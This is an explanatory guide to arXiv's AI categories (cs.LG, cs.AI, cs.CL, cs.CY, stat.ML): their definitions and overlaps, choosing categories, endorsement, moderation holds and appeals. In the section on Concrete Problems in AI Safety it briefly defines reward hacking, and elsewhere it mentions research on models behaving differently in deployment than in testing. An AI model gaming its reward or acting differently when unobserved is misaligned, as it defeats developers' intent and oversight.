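# arXiv's categories for AI papers: cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CY and stat.ML

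## How arXiv files papers and what the five categories cover

arXiv (pronounced "archive", since the X stands for the Greek letter chi) is a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has reviewed them. It opened in 1991 as a server for high-energy physics at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Cornell University took over its administration in 2001, and it is now an independent nonprofit. Most papers on AI and AI safety appear there first. arXiv does no peer review. Volunteer experts, the moderators, check that a submission suits its subject heading and meets minimum scholarly standards, and the papers that pass go public in an announcement, normally on five evenings a week.

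arXiv's word for a subject heading is "category". The official list, the *Category Taxonomy*, has three levels: groups contain archives, and archives contain categories. Physics is a group of many archives, among them astrophysics and condensed matter. Computer science and statistics are simpler, because each is a group with one archive of the same name. A category's identifier gives the archive first and the subject second, so cs.LG is machine learning within computer science and stat.ML is machine learning within statistics. The cs archive has 40 categories and the stat archive six, counting a few aliases, which are second names for a category in another archive. For example, cs.SY (systems and control) is an alias for eess.SY, in the electrical engineering archive. None of the five categories most used for AI work (cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CY and stat.ML) is an alias.

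Every submission needs exactly one primary category, the main heading under which arXiv files it. The author can add other categories, called cross-lists, and the paper then also appears in their daily listings and mailings. For example, *Authors and titles for recent submissions* (2025), arXiv's running list for machine learning, has an entry for 13 March 2025 for Changxiao Cai and Gen Li's theoretical paper on diffusion models, a family of generative models. Its primary category, cs.LG, comes first, followed by the cross-lists cs.IT (information theory), math.ST (statistics theory) and stat.ML, so the paper appears in three archives (cs, math and stat). arXiv was already using this order in December 1997, when it told mathematicians to separate several subject classes with semicolons and put the primary one first, according to the *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020*.

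A paper's identifier used to contain its archive, as in math.DG/0307245, and arXiv could not change the primary category once it had announced the paper. The identifiers introduced in April 2007 contain no subject, and moderators can now move a paper before or after announcement.

### The five definitions

The cs.AI (Artificial Intelligence) category covers "all areas of AI except" vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems (several programs that interact) and natural language processing, because each of those has its own category. The remaining topics look old-fashioned: expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists; theorem proving; knowledge representation, which encodes facts in a form a program can reason with; planning; and uncertainty. Halpern (1998), a paper on logics of knowledge, fits this description. Its primary category is cs.AI, and it is cross-listed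 only in cs.LO (logic in computer science).

Some evidence suggests that papers in cs.AI once matched the definition. In an undated analysis of how deep learning spread through arXiv, the British innovation foundation Nesta did not find cs.AI among the fast adopters. It said a cursory look at the papers suggested a stronger focus on traditional methods. Authors now cross-list papers on language-model reasoning to cs.AI, so practice is looser than the definition.

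cs.LG (Machine Learning) is the broadest of the five. It takes papers on "all aspects of machine learning research", and the examples are supervised learning (from labelled data), unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data), reinforcement learning (from rewards) and bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs). The definition then adds robustness, explanation, fairness and methodology. That brings in a good deal of what safety researchers do, such as attacking a classifier with doctored inputs or working out why a network gave a particular answer. Applications are welcome too: cs.LG is "an appropriate primary category" for them, and the definition does not require the method to be new. A paper that uses a standard network to forecast coastal flooding can have its home there. The letters LG presumably come from "Learning", the shorter name that arXiv still uses for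 the category in its entry on game theory.

cs.CL (Computation and Language) covers natural language processing, meaning the handling of human language by computer, but most of its definition concerns what doesn't belong there. Work on artificial languages, such as programming languages, logics and formal systems, is excluded unless it explicitly addresses natural-language issues. arXiv interprets those issues broadly, to include computational linguistics, speech and text retrieval. A paper on compilers therefore doesn't belong in cs.CL, but one on turning English requests into code could. A paper on a model that only repairs code, without any English, is a harder case, though the definition suggests it doesn't belong.

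cs.CY (Computers and Society) is for work on the social effects of computers, on the ethics of computing, on law and public policy that concern information technology, and on computers in education. The definition does not mention AI, but it hardly needs to. An analysis of the European Union's AI Act fits under policy or law, and a study of chatbots in classrooms fits under education. Nor is there any condition about method, so a legal argument is as much at home in cs.CY as a survey or an experiment.

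stat.ML is also called Machine Learning, which confuses newcomers. Its list of topics runs close to that of cs.LG and adds semi-supervised learning (from a mix of labelled and unlabelled data), graphical models (which draw the dependencies among variables as a network) and high-dimensional inference (statistics with very many variables). The condition comes at the end: the papers it covers are those "with a statistical or theoretical grounding". arXiv does not spell out how much grounding is enough.

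### Where the definitions overlap and where they are silent

cs.LG and stat.ML both list supervised learning, unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning and bandits. A proof that a bandit algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed choice fully meets both definitions, and neither takes precedence. A paper that applies a standard network to hospital records meets only the cs.LG definition, unless it also includes substantial statistical work. Fairness creates an overlap between cs.LG, which lists it by name, and cs.CY, which covers ethics and law. Papers on training language models qualify for both cs.LG and cs.CL because they apply machine learning to natural language.

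cs.AI ought to have a claim as well, but on a literal reading its definition shuts out most work on language models. It does so twice over, since these models are products of machine learning and they process natural language. The trouble is that the definition mixes subjects with methods. Planning and theorem proving are things a program might do, while machine learning is a way of getting it to do them. As long as planners and provers ran on hand-written logic, the two seldom collided. A language model that proves theorems falls inside cs.AI by its subject and outside it by its method, and the taxonomy has no rule for settling the matter.

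None of the five definitions mentions AI safety or alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some definitions do name parts of the field: cs.LG lists robustness and explanation, and cs.CY lists public policy. None names research on whether a model behaves differently in deployment than it did in testing. A study of that kind goes in cs.LG or cs.CL because of the type of model it examines, regardless of its research question. A reader therefore cannot find all the safety papers by following one category.

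The gaps in vocabulary go beyond safety. "Deep learning" and "written language modeling" do appear in the taxonomy, but in the entry for eess.AS (Audio and Speech Processing). The taxonomy lists neural networks under cs.NE (Neural and Evolutionary Computing), along with genetic algorithms and artificial life. Someone who filed strictly by keyword would therefore send a paper on a large language model to eess.AS or cs.NE.

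### The ACM codes and the scheme of 1998

The definitions of cs.AI, cs.CL and cs.CY include codes such as I.2.7, while those of cs.LG and stat.ML have none. The codes are subject classes from an older version of the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) Computing Classification System. I.2 stands for artificial intelligence, and the last number stands for a part of it: I.2.7 is language, I.2.9 is robotics and I.2.10 is vision. The cs.CL definition includes only I.2.7. The cs.AI definition includes six parts of I.2, including I.2.4 and I.2.11, and the cs.CY definition includes six classes under the letter K (K.0, K.2, K.3, K.4, K.5 and K.7).

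The ACM codes match arXiv's categories only loosely, and arXiv puts "roughly" in front of most of them. I.2.11 appears under cs.MA, the category for multiagent systems, and also under cs.AI, which is supposed to exclude them. I.2.6, the ACM's class for learning, appears under cs.NE but not under cs.LG. The ACM switched to a scheme of named headings in 2012, so I.2.4 can't be found by browsing the current version. For someone filing a paper today, the codes are little more than a hint about scope. A paper's record also has a separate field for the codes, which contains I.2.4 and F.4.1 for Halpern's 1998 paper.

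The computer science archive has both systems because its founders could not settle on one. In May 1997 a committee under the ACM's Publications Board began to plan an online repository for computing research. According to Halpern and Lagoze's *The Computing Research Repository*, the ACM's classification was stable and covered all of computing, but it did not match well the areas in which academic computer scientists worked, and the committee had trouble working out who would moderate its headings. So the committee drew up its own list of subject areas, each with a moderator, and asked authors to choose both from that list and from roughly 100 ACM headings for a primary class.

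The repository ran on the Los Alamos software and opened on 15 September 1998. arXiv's announcement listed 32 subject classes; Halpern and Lagoze counted 33. One of them, cs.CL, grew out of cmp-lg, an older arXiv archive for computation and language. arXiv merged cmp-lg into the new repository and moved its e-mail subscribers across at the same time. Looking back on the first year, Halpern reported in *CoRR* a total of about 1,800 papers, about 900 of which had come from cmp-lg. New submissions were arriving at slightly under one a day.

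Halpern wrote that the subject areas were "not mutually exclusive" and did not yet cover all of computing. He expected the organisers to add, subdivide and perhaps delete areas as demand changed.

Roth (2026), a historian and sociologist, traces preprint headings to the library of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The library began soliciting preprints in the late 1950s and sorted them under headings such as "detectors" and "accelerators", which reflected what CERN's physicists worked on. Roth argues that such categories only look neutral. His evidence is all from physics, but his argument also fits a committee that chose its headings partly by where it could find volunteers fairly well.

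### Why machine learning has two categories

arXiv first filed statistics under mathematics. An early newsletter of the Bernoulli Society, an international association for probability and statistics, mentions plans to split a statistics section, math.ST, off from the probability section, math.PR. Statistics became a separate archive on 1 April 2007, according to *About the Statistics Archive*.

Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who coordinated the advisory committee for the new statistics archive, announced the archive in the IMS Bulletin (2007), the newsletter of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. The institute and the Bernoulli Society sponsored it and planned to post articles from their statistics journals there, so it had a ready supply of papers from people who thought of themselves as statisticians. Its five original categories were applications, computation,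 methodology, theory and machine learning. The definition of stat.ML then listed only classification, graphical models and high-dimensional inference, and the last two are still in it. The four topics that stat.ML now shares with cs.LG were all added later, as was the clause about statistical or theoretical grounding.

Wasserman gave no reason for a second machine learning category and did not mention cs.LG. The simplest explanation is that computer scientists and statisticians each organised an archive around their own subfields, nine years apart, and both count machine learning as one of theirs.

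arXiv had ways to join the two. The 2007 announcement linked the new theory category, stat.TH, to math.ST, so that a submission to one would automatically appear in the other. In the same year arXiv made math.IT an alias for cs.IT, and in June 2019 it merged the mathematics and computer science categories for numerical analysis. It has not done the same for machine learning. A paper with cs.LG as its primary category appears in stat.ML only through a cross-list, like the one on Cai and Li's paper.

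## Choosing a primary category and cross-lists

Because the definitions overlap, many AI papers have two or three defensible homes, and the author has to pick one. It helps to go in this order:

1. Write down the paper's main contribution in one sentence, without the motivation.
2. Compare that sentence with the definitions in the *Category Taxonomy*, exclusions included.
3. Make the best match the primary category.
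4. Add a cross-list only if people who read that category could use the paper in their own work.

The first step matters most, because the opening of an abstract can mislead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contributes a list of five technical research problems, so cs.CY is a poor match, even though the abstract begins with the potential impacts of AI on society.

arXiv's taxonomy includes rules for choosing the primary category between some pairs. Program verification should probably go to cs.LO (logic), even though it is a way of checking software, and the semantics of programming languages should go to cs.PL (programming languages), even though it uses a lot of logic. The taxonomy has no such rules for choosing among the five AI categories. For difficult cases, authors can also check the arXiv blog post "arXiv Machine Learning Classification Guide", which is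 listed under moderation in the index *Posts by Jim*.

Like AI safety, data visualisation has no arXiv category of its own. The organisers of IEEE VIS, a data visualisation conference, suggest that authors use cs.HC (human-computer interaction), cs.GR (graphics) or cs.LG, or another category if it fits better. Safety researchers can likewise choose a category based on what the paper does rather than on the field they belong to.

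### cs.LG or stat.ML

A new training method usually belongs in cs.LG, and a generalisation bound usually belongs in stat.ML. The evidence for a training method is mostly experiments showing that it scores better than the alternatives. A generalisation bound is a proven limit on how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on its training data.

If someone tests 1,000 fixed classifiers on 10,000 examples drawn at random, a textbook bound shows that, with at least 95% probability, none has a true error rate more than 2.3 percentage points above its measured rate. The bound holds however the classifiers were built, and proving it requires no experiment. A paper that improves on such a bound has the "statistical or theoretical grounding" that stat.ML requires.

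Many papers propose a method and also prove something about it. Their authors can choose a primary category by asking which part would be worth publishing alone. If the theorem is there mainly to reassure reviewers, cs.LG is the better primary.

The first entry in *Authors and titles for April 2024* (2024), one of arXiv's monthly lists for stat.ML, is an easy case. Paweł Teisseyre, Konrad Furmańczyk and Jan Mielniczuk wrote about data in which only some of the positive examples are labelled. In medical records, for example, the diagnosed patients are ill, but the undiagnosed ones may be ill or healthy. The paper is about verifying the common assumption that the labelled positives are a random sample of all the positives. Checking an assumption like this is a statistical problem, so stat.ML suits the paper as its primary category. The authors cross-listed it to cs.LG, whose readers use methods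 that depend on the assumption. cs.LG could also have been a reasonable primary, since learning from partly labelled data is well within its scope.

A neural network in a paper's title doesn't determine its primary category. The first paper in *Authors and titles for December 2019* (2019), another stat.ML list, is by Simone Rossi, Sebastien Marmin and Maurizio Filippone, and was accepted by a workshop on Bayesian deep learning. It is about variational inference, a way of approximating probability distributions that are too hard to compute exactly, which is a statistical problem with or without deep networks. But the title also mentions efficiency, and an author who cared most about the speed-up could have chosen cs.LG. Cai and Li chose cs.LG for their paper on diffusion models and cross-listed it to stat.ML, although the paper is theoretical and would have met the stat.ML definition. The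 primary categories of both papers seem reasonable.

### Has arXiv ever cross-listed the two by default?

There is no sign of an official rule for automatic cross-listing between cs.LG and stat.ML. The *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020* has notices about much smaller changes to the categories, but none from 2016 onwards about automatic cross-listing between these two. This is weak evidence, since arXiv could have changed its submission form without announcing it. Better evidence is that some cs.LG papers from 2019 and many recent ones have no stat.ML cross-list, so any rule that automatically added stat.ML to cs.LG papers had exceptions.

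A default cross-list from stat.ML to cs.LG is harder to rule out. The first stat.ML paper of April 2024 is cross-listed to cs.LG, as are the first two in *Authors and titles for stat.ML in Jan 2025* (2025). Entries from 2020 and 2026 follow the same pattern. Habit would explain this equally well, because a statistician who wants machine learning researchers to see a paper has an obvious reason to add cs.LG.

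The sizes of the monthly stat.ML lists suggest that the habit of cross-listing cs.LG papers to stat.ML has weakened. The list had 1,047 entries in December 2019, 318 in January 2021 (*Authors and titles for stat.ML in Jan 2021*, 2021) and 355 in April 2024. Meanwhile, total submissions to arXiv grew from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, according to Gault (2026), a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media.

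The totals can't confirm that guess because they combine papers whose primary category is stat.ML with cross-lists from other categories. A copy of a monthly list made before the month ends is also incomplete. The January 2025 list, with only 68 entries, is probably such a copy, and the January 2021 list may be another. Finding the share of papers that the two categories have in common would require counting the subject lines of individual papers over several complete months.

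### cs.LG or cs.CL for language models

One way to choose the primary category for a paper on language models is to ask whether its result would still hold for other kinds of data, such as images or protein sequences. If it would, the contribution is to machine learning, and cs.LG is the better primary. This applies to a faster optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training), even if its inventor tried it only on language models. A study of why models translate Finnish badly belongs in cs.CL because its result is specific to language.

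Training methods for chatbots are harder to categorise. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using a written list of principles, without human labels for harmful outputs. They had a model answer prompts, criticise its own answers and revise them, then trained the original model further on the revisions. Next they had a model judge which of two answers was better, trained a preference model on those judgements, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

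*Constitutional AI* has cs.CL as its primary category and cs.AI as its only cross-list, although it describes a training method and a one-sentence summary would suggest cs.LG. The choice of cs.CL is defensible because the principles, critiques and revisions are all in natural language, and the method would hardly make sense without it. The omission of cs.LG is odder. The method's two phases are supervised learning and reinforcement learning, both of which are named in the cs.LG definition, while the cs.AI definition excludes both machine learning and language. A cross-list to cs.LG would therefore have followed the taxonomy more closely than the one to cs.AI.

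### When cs.AI is the better primary

cs.AI suits a paper whose contribution concerns planning, reasoning, the representation of knowledge or uncertainty, and in which the learning method is incidental. Suppose a researcher gets a language model to plan delivery routes by having it draft a plan, check it against a list of constraints and repair it. The new part is the planning procedure, so cs.AI is a good home. If the researcher had instead trained the model on a million solved routes, the new part would be the training, and cs.LG would fit better. Having "AI" in the title is not a reason to choose cs.AI.

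"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, has cs.AI as its primary category and cs.LG as a cross-list. Under arXiv's definitions, cs.LG should have been the primary and cs.AI the cross-list. The paper covers accidents in machine learning systems, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorts five problems by origin. Side effects and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) come from a wrong objective. Scalable supervision concerns an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often. Safe exploration and distributional shift, in which a system meets data unlike the data it learned from, concern the learning process itself. All five are machine learning problems, and distributional shift is a standard topic in robustness, which the cs.LG definition includes.

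arXiv defines artificial intelligence much more narrowly than people ordinarily do, but in the ordinary sense there is a case for choosing cs.AI. The paper addresses the safety of AI systems in general, and several of its problems concern agents that act in the world, which AI researchers studied long before machine learning dominated the field.

Sometimes a category outside these five is the best choice. Papers on attacks on models and defences against them fit cs.CR (cryptography and security), studies of how people use AI systems fit cs.HC, work on groups of interacting agents fits cs.MA, and work on wages or productivity fits econ.GN (general economics).

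### cs.CY for governance and social impact

Most papers on AI governance belong in cs.CY, which doesn't require a technical result. For example, a paper might propose that governments set safety standards for the developers of the most capable models, require those developers to register, and empower an authority to license them. The paper is about AI, but it contributes a policy, so its primary category is cs.CY. An ethical argument about whether companies may train models on private letters also fits there.

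The primary category for an audit depends on whether its main contribution is a finding or a method. If a team runs known tests on a hiring system and finds that it rejects older applicants more often, the finding is about the system's effect on people, and cs.CY is right. If the team invents a new test for such disparities and uses the hiring system to demonstrate it, the contribution is a method, and cs.LG is a better fit because its definition includes fairness.

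Papers on AI's effects on labour fit cs.CY, which covers the social impact of computers. A study that estimates wage changes from payroll records, written by economists for economists, is closer to econ.GN, with cs.CY as a sensible cross-list. A paper predicting when AI will reach some level of ability could go in cs.GL (general literature), since its definition, read literally, includes "predictions of future trends". A paper about what would happen to society afterwards should go in cs.CY.

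Governance papers that contain experiments are the hardest to categorize. Suppose a paper argues that regulators should require tests for dangerous capabilities, and it reports such tests on five models to show that the results change with the wording of the prompt. One way to decide is to ask whether a technical reader would still want the paper without its policy argument. If the finding about wording is new, the primary category should be cs.LG or cs.CL, with cs.CY as a cross-list. If researchers already know it and it only supports the recommendation, the paper belongs in cs.CY.

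Splitting the work into a technical paper and a policy paper is a less attractive option than it used to be. Since October 2026 arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month, and Gault reports that arXiv has complained about, among other things, papers split from a single study. The policy paper could also be subject to the restrictions on computer science position papers in place since late 2025.

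A cross-list from cs.CY to cs.LG is justified when the paper contains something that a machine learning researcher could use, such as a dataset, a test or a measurement. A cross-list to cs.AI is harder to justify because that category's definition doesn't include policy. It is easiest to justify when the governance question depends on a topic that the definition does include, such as how a system should handle uncertainty before it acts. On a strict reading of the definition, the licensing proposal would not qualify, although many AI researchers might want to see it.

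### How many cross-lists to add

arXiv's own guidance on cross-lists is brief. Authors may add related categories, and moderators may remove the ones they consider inappropriate. That leaves "related" open, and authors interpret it generously.

"Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning", a January 2025 entry in stat.ML, presents a new framework for labelling data. In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples that a person should label next, so that fewer labels are needed. The paper is cross-listed in cs.AI, cs.HC and cs.LG. cs.LG is an obvious choice. cs.HC fits if the paper examines how people label or how their mistakes affect the result, since researchers in human-computer interaction could learn from that, but not if the human is just a source of labels. cs.AI is the hardest to justify, because mentioning AI systems in the subtitle isn't enough to bring a paper within the category's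 definition.

"Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting", the paper just before it in the same list, has cs.LG and two statistics categories, applications and methodology. Those are sensible cross-lists for a paper on evaluation with very many variables. An author who chose categories by keyword might have added cs.CY because the title includes "policies".

An author can still correct a bad choice of category before the paper is public. The *Submission Guidelines* describe an "Unsubmit" button that takes a paper out of the queue and reopens it for editing. Using it may delay the announcement, because arXiv schedules that by the time of resubmission.

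### Endorsement

arXiv may require new users to get an endorsement from an established author before they can post in a subject area, so they may not be able to use the best category straight away. Experienced users may also need an endorsement when they move to a new category.

Until January 2026, an academic e-mail address was enough by itself to satisfy this rule, Gault reports. arXiv stopped accepting institutional addresses for this purpose on 21 January, according to the *latest news* page of its blog. New authors now generally need an established author to vouch for them.

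arXiv still endorses some accounts automatically. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, an account may qualify if it has an institutional address and its owner has also claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. A doctoral student whose supervisor has posted their joint work may therefore be endorsed automatically, while a student with no earlier paper has to find an endorser. The change matters most to beginners at universities and research institutes, because independent researchers never had an institutional address to rely on.

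According to arXiv's support page *How do I become an endorser?*, authors usually need two to five papers, depending on the subject area, first posted between three months and five years ago. Endorsers must also have an active endorsement in the area themselves.

An author who needs an endorser begins a submission and selects a category, and arXiv then e-mails a link to pass on to the endorser. The author can look for one through recent arXiv papers that the new paper cites. A link at the foot of each abstract page shows which of that paper's authors can endorse, and the submitter's address is available under the submission history. For example, the page for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists Jacob Steinhardt as the submitter. However, a paper from 2016 no longer counts towards the number of papers an endorser needs, so newer papers are a better place to look. It is fine to send a few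 people a copy of the paper, but arXiv considers mass e-mails inappropriate.

Researchers who don't know an applicant may well refuse to endorse them. Martin Monperrus, a researcher, receives many endorsement requests and attributes part of the increase to generative AI. He has published a protocol that requires applicants to meet three conditions, the first of which is having a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity.

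The scope of an endorsement can affect the choice of category. In most fields an endorsement covers a whole archive, so someone who has posted in cs.LG can probably post in cs.CY without a new one. stat.ML and econ.GN are in other archives and may require another endorsement. The mathematics page, as worded, requires one for each category. A newcomer who knows endorsers in computer science but none in statistics therefore has a practical reason to file a paper on a generalisation bound in cs.LG, and the category definitions allow it. Choosing a category only because a willing endorser works there is a bad idea. Endorsers are supposed to check that the paper suits the subject area, and if an endorser fails to do so, moderators can still move the paper.

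## What moderators do with the choice: holds, reclassification and appeals

An author's choice of category is only a proposal. arXiv can reclassify or decline any submission, and submitters agree in advance to waive claims over how it classifies their work.

### From upload to announcement

arXiv's help page *Submission Status* lists four states for a new submission. It is "incomplete" while the author is working on it, and arXiv deletes it after 14 days without a change. Once the author submits it, it is "processing" while arXiv's software analyses it, usually briefly. It then becomes either "submitted", if it is in the queue for announcement, or "on hold", if staff or moderators need to check something first.

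Some holds are technical. *Why is my submission on Hold?* lists common causes, including references that don't display properly, line numbers in the margin and PDFs whose text a computer can't read. Staff write to the author if something needs fixing. arXiv sends no regular updates about moderation holds, and the author doesn't have to do anything. A held paper does not expire, and deleting and resubmitting it only makes the wait longer. Authors may contact arXiv after 48 hours, but a hold of several days is not unusual.

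A hold can also affect the paper's identifier, which arXiv assigns at announcement and does not back-date (*Availability of submissions*). A paper submitted on 30 October and released on 9 November therefore gets a November identifier, and its author can't know it in advance.

Moderators hold the highest degree in their field, usually a doctorate, and are approved by arXiv's staff and an advisory committee for the discipline. Besides the category, moderators check whether a paper has the ordinary parts of a scholarly article, keeps a reasonably neutral tone and would interest researchers in the field. arXiv may decline course projects, research proposals, news and material about political causes. It lets authors use generative AI but requires them to report any significant use and holds them responsible for any errors. Gault reports that in May 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for people who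 submit "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written papers.

Moderators glance at a submission and usually judge it by its title and abstract, according to *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), an FAQ about preprints. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, found much the same in interviews with five physics moderators. They looked for names they knew, standard topics and suitable references, and read very few papers in full, although one had occasionally spent two or three hours on a doubtful case. An author who wants a particular category should therefore make the case for it in the abstract. If the abstract of a paper on a new fairness test spends four sentences on discrimination in hiring and one on the test, a moderator could easily take it for a cs.CY paper.

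### How long papers wait

In July 2026 a researcher whose paper was on hold collected the submission and announcement dates of 63,847 papers to find out whether delays had become worse. The table gives the delays in working days for the five AI categories. Each paper counts only under its primary category.

| Category | Papers in the sample | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
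| cs.CY | 1,764 | 6.04 | 2 | 21 |
| cs.CL | 481 | 2.31 | 1 | 2 |
| cs.AI | 7,290 | 2.02 | 1 | 2 |
| cs.LG | 803 | 1.73 | 1 | 2 |
| stat.ML | 1,032 | 1.47 | 1 | 2 |

The mean for cs.CY is three times the median because a minority of papers waited very long. Suppose four papers wait one day, five wait two days and one waits 46. The median is two days, but the mean is six. A typical cs.CY paper came out about as fast as any other, but one in ten took 21 working days or more, which is over four weeks. That risk matters to an author with a deadline. In cs.CL and cs.AI the mean is even higher than the 90th percentile, so a few very slow papers must account for much of it.

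For 2015 to early 2026, the researcher used Internet Archive copies of announcement pages, spaced about three months apart, and added arXiv's own listings for the latest 90 days. The sample has nine times as many papers from cs.AI as from cs.LG, which can't reflect their real sizes, and one category's papers may come mostly from different years than another's. With sampling this uneven, the differences among the four faster categories are too small to mean much, but the gap between them and cs.CY is harder to dismiss. All the figures leave out papers that arXiv declined or was still holding.

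The researcher thinks many people don't know cs.CY exists, so they submit to another category and wait while moderators move the paper, as apparently happened with the researcher's own submission. This is a guess, since the data don't show which papers moderators reclassified. It fits fairly well with the categories that have similar delays, which are general physics, general mathematics and "other computer science". These receive papers that don't clearly belong in another category. But moderators may also need longer to decide whether a paper about society is research.

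The analysis found no lasting rise in overall delays up to July 2026. Three months later Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small group of authors was submitting so many poor papers that good ones could be delayed by days or weeks. Both may be right, because submissions reached a record in September, after the analysis, and long waits for a few authors can be too rare to noticeably change an average over all of arXiv.

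### How moderators and software sort papers

Moderators can change a paper's primary category and cross-lists even after it is public, but they don't enforce the category definitions strictly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, is still in cs.AI rather than cs.LG after ten years.

In physics a decade ago, moderators moved papers to another category much more often than they rejected them. One moderator told Reyes-Galindo that he had rejected perhaps three to five papers in ten years, whereas recategorisation "happens rather frequently". Reyes-Galindo also cites an analysis of all physics submissions from July 2014 to June 2015, in which just under 1% were rejected outright.

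Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, told Reyes-Galindo about software that helped sort papers by subject using their technical words. It was a naive Bayes filter, a standard type of classifier. Roughly, for each category, the program takes the category's share of all papers and multiplies it by the frequency of each of the new paper's words among papers already in that category. It then chooses the category with the largest product. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as if they occurred independently of one another.

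Suppose "gradient" is 30 times as common in cs.LG as in cs.CY, and "legislation" is 60 times as common in cs.CY as in cs.LG. A paper that uses each word once has odds of two to one in favour of cs.CY. If cs.LG receives ten times as many papers, the odds become five to one in favour of cs.LG. A real paper has hundreds of such words, so the result is usually much clearer.

The classifier occasionally could not place a paper in any category, and Ginsparg found that these papers were often fringe science. A separate filter ignored technical words and counted only very common ones, such as "the" and "of". People trained in a field use even these words in characteristic proportions, so papers by outsiders stood out, a result Ginsparg called "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

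Moderators saw the classifier's scores. One said that he didn't always agree with them but that they usually matched the category he had in mind. Reyes-Galindo noticed a loop in which moderators' decisions were used to update the filters, and moderators saw the filters' output when they made new decisions. Such a system tends to repeat old decisions, which is awkward for a subject like AI safety, whose papers have never had a single category.

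This account describes arXiv in 2015 and is based on interviews about physics. *Preprint Déjà Vu* confirms that arXiv was using machine learning in 2017 to flag papers and hold them for human attention. *Submission Status* still mentions automated checks but gives no details, so the present system may work quite differently.

### How to appeal

Authors can appeal against a paper's classification or against a decision to decline it. The procedure is in *Appealing a moderation decision*:

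1. Send the appeal through arXiv's user support portal. Do not write to moderators directly.
2. Include the submission number or arXiv identifier and any earlier correspondence. If arXiv declined the paper, attach a PDF.
3. Describe the research in detail and explain how it fits the definition of the category requested.
4. Wait for staff to confirm, with a ticket number, that the appeal has gone to an appellate moderator. Most appeals take up to two weeks. After four weeks the author may ask for news.

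An author can influence the outcome at the third step. Suppose a moderator has moved the fairness test paper from cs.LG to cs.CY. A good appeal would state that the contribution is a new statistical test, say where the paper derives and evaluates it, and point out that the cs.LG definition mentions fairness. Saying that the authors work in a machine learning department or that similar papers are in cs.LG won't help much. arXiv will not consider repeated requests that add no new information, so the full argument belongs in the first message.

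If the appeal fails, the decision is final and comes without detailed feedback. The chair of the section's editorial committee can look into procedural problems but is very unlikely to overrule a moderator on content. In some cases arXiv will not consider an appeal until a journal has accepted the paper.

A successful appeal may also have limited value. When arXiv reclassifies a paper that is already public, it does not announce the paper in the new category, so subscribers to that category never get it in their daily mailing. It is much better to have the right category before the paper is announced.

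### The Helbig dispute

In 2020, the astrophysicist Phillip Helbig unsuccessfully appealed arXiv's reclassification of his paper. It reviewed the flatness problem, the question of why the universe's geometry is so close to flat, and was published in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, one of the field's main journals. Helbig had submitted it to arXiv's astrophysics archive, and arXiv moved it to general physics. Baez and Helbig (2022) made the case public on a blog, where John Baez introduced Helbig's long account.

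The main complaint about reclassification was that papers were moved to general physics. Reyes-Galindo describes that category as an unofficial quarantine for papers that come from legitimate authors but interest none of the specialised communities, and he quotes physicists who call it a trash bin. Ginsparg told him that a move there was "not a devastating black mark", though it looked odd. Helbig considered it worse than not being on arXiv at all.

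By his account, arXiv gave him a reason only after more than three months and the intervention of the cosmologist Max Tegmark. It said the paper lacked "substantiveness". The appeal ended after more than four months, and the paper never appeared on arXiv. arXiv turned down his offer to leave the paper in general physics with a cross-list to astrophysics, and told him that he could not withdraw it. The chair of the physics advisory committee said that he could not investigate individual submissions, and Cornell declined to interfere.

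arXiv's side is known only from the replies that Baez and Helbig quote. Steinn Sigurdsson, its scientific director, wrote that arXiv does not discuss individual papers with third parties. He added that people sue arXiv, and that legal advice and court rulings constrain how it handles appeals over published papers, as does SCOAP3, an arrangement that pays for open access to particle physics journals. Tegmark heard something similar: arXiv could not favour any one journal or publisher, for legal reasons. That would explain why publication in a good journal did not settle the matter. It doesn't explain why this paper was unsuitable for astrophysics, and Baez wrote that he did not understand the argument about SCOAP3.

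Helbig suspected, without direct evidence, that arXiv deliberately puts some sound papers in general physics so that cranks whose work is there have less to complain about. Baez, who thought the paper clearly belonged in astrophysics, had a simpler explanation for the limited appeals. He said that some rejected authors will argue forever and arXiv can't let them. That is a fair reason to make decisions final, but a weaker one for giving an author a one-word explanation after three months.

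Helbig asked for several changes, including concrete reasons for every reclassification, a chance for the author to withdraw the paper first, and an outside body with power to overrule arXiv. Under the current procedure, arXiv still makes the final decision and does not promise detailed reasons. A move between two AI categories would normally do less harm, because cs.LG and cs.CY both have real audiences, but an author who objects to such a move has the same appeal process that Helbig had.

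### Reviews and position papers in computer science

arXiv now considers review articles (also called surveys) and position papers in computer science only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference. A review article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. arXiv announced this rule in *Attention Authors* on 31 October 2025. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and without it arXiv will probably reject the paper.

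Ordinary research papers need no prior acceptance under the rule. 404 Media corrected an early story that implied arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper still under peer review. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, arXiv does not regard the rule as new, and research on the social impact of technology is exempt. Such research is a large part of cs.CY's scope. Other fields may adopt the same practice later.

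arXiv's reason was volume. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and language models had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. Moderators can't judge a survey properly from its abstract, so arXiv in effect left that judgement to journals and conferences.

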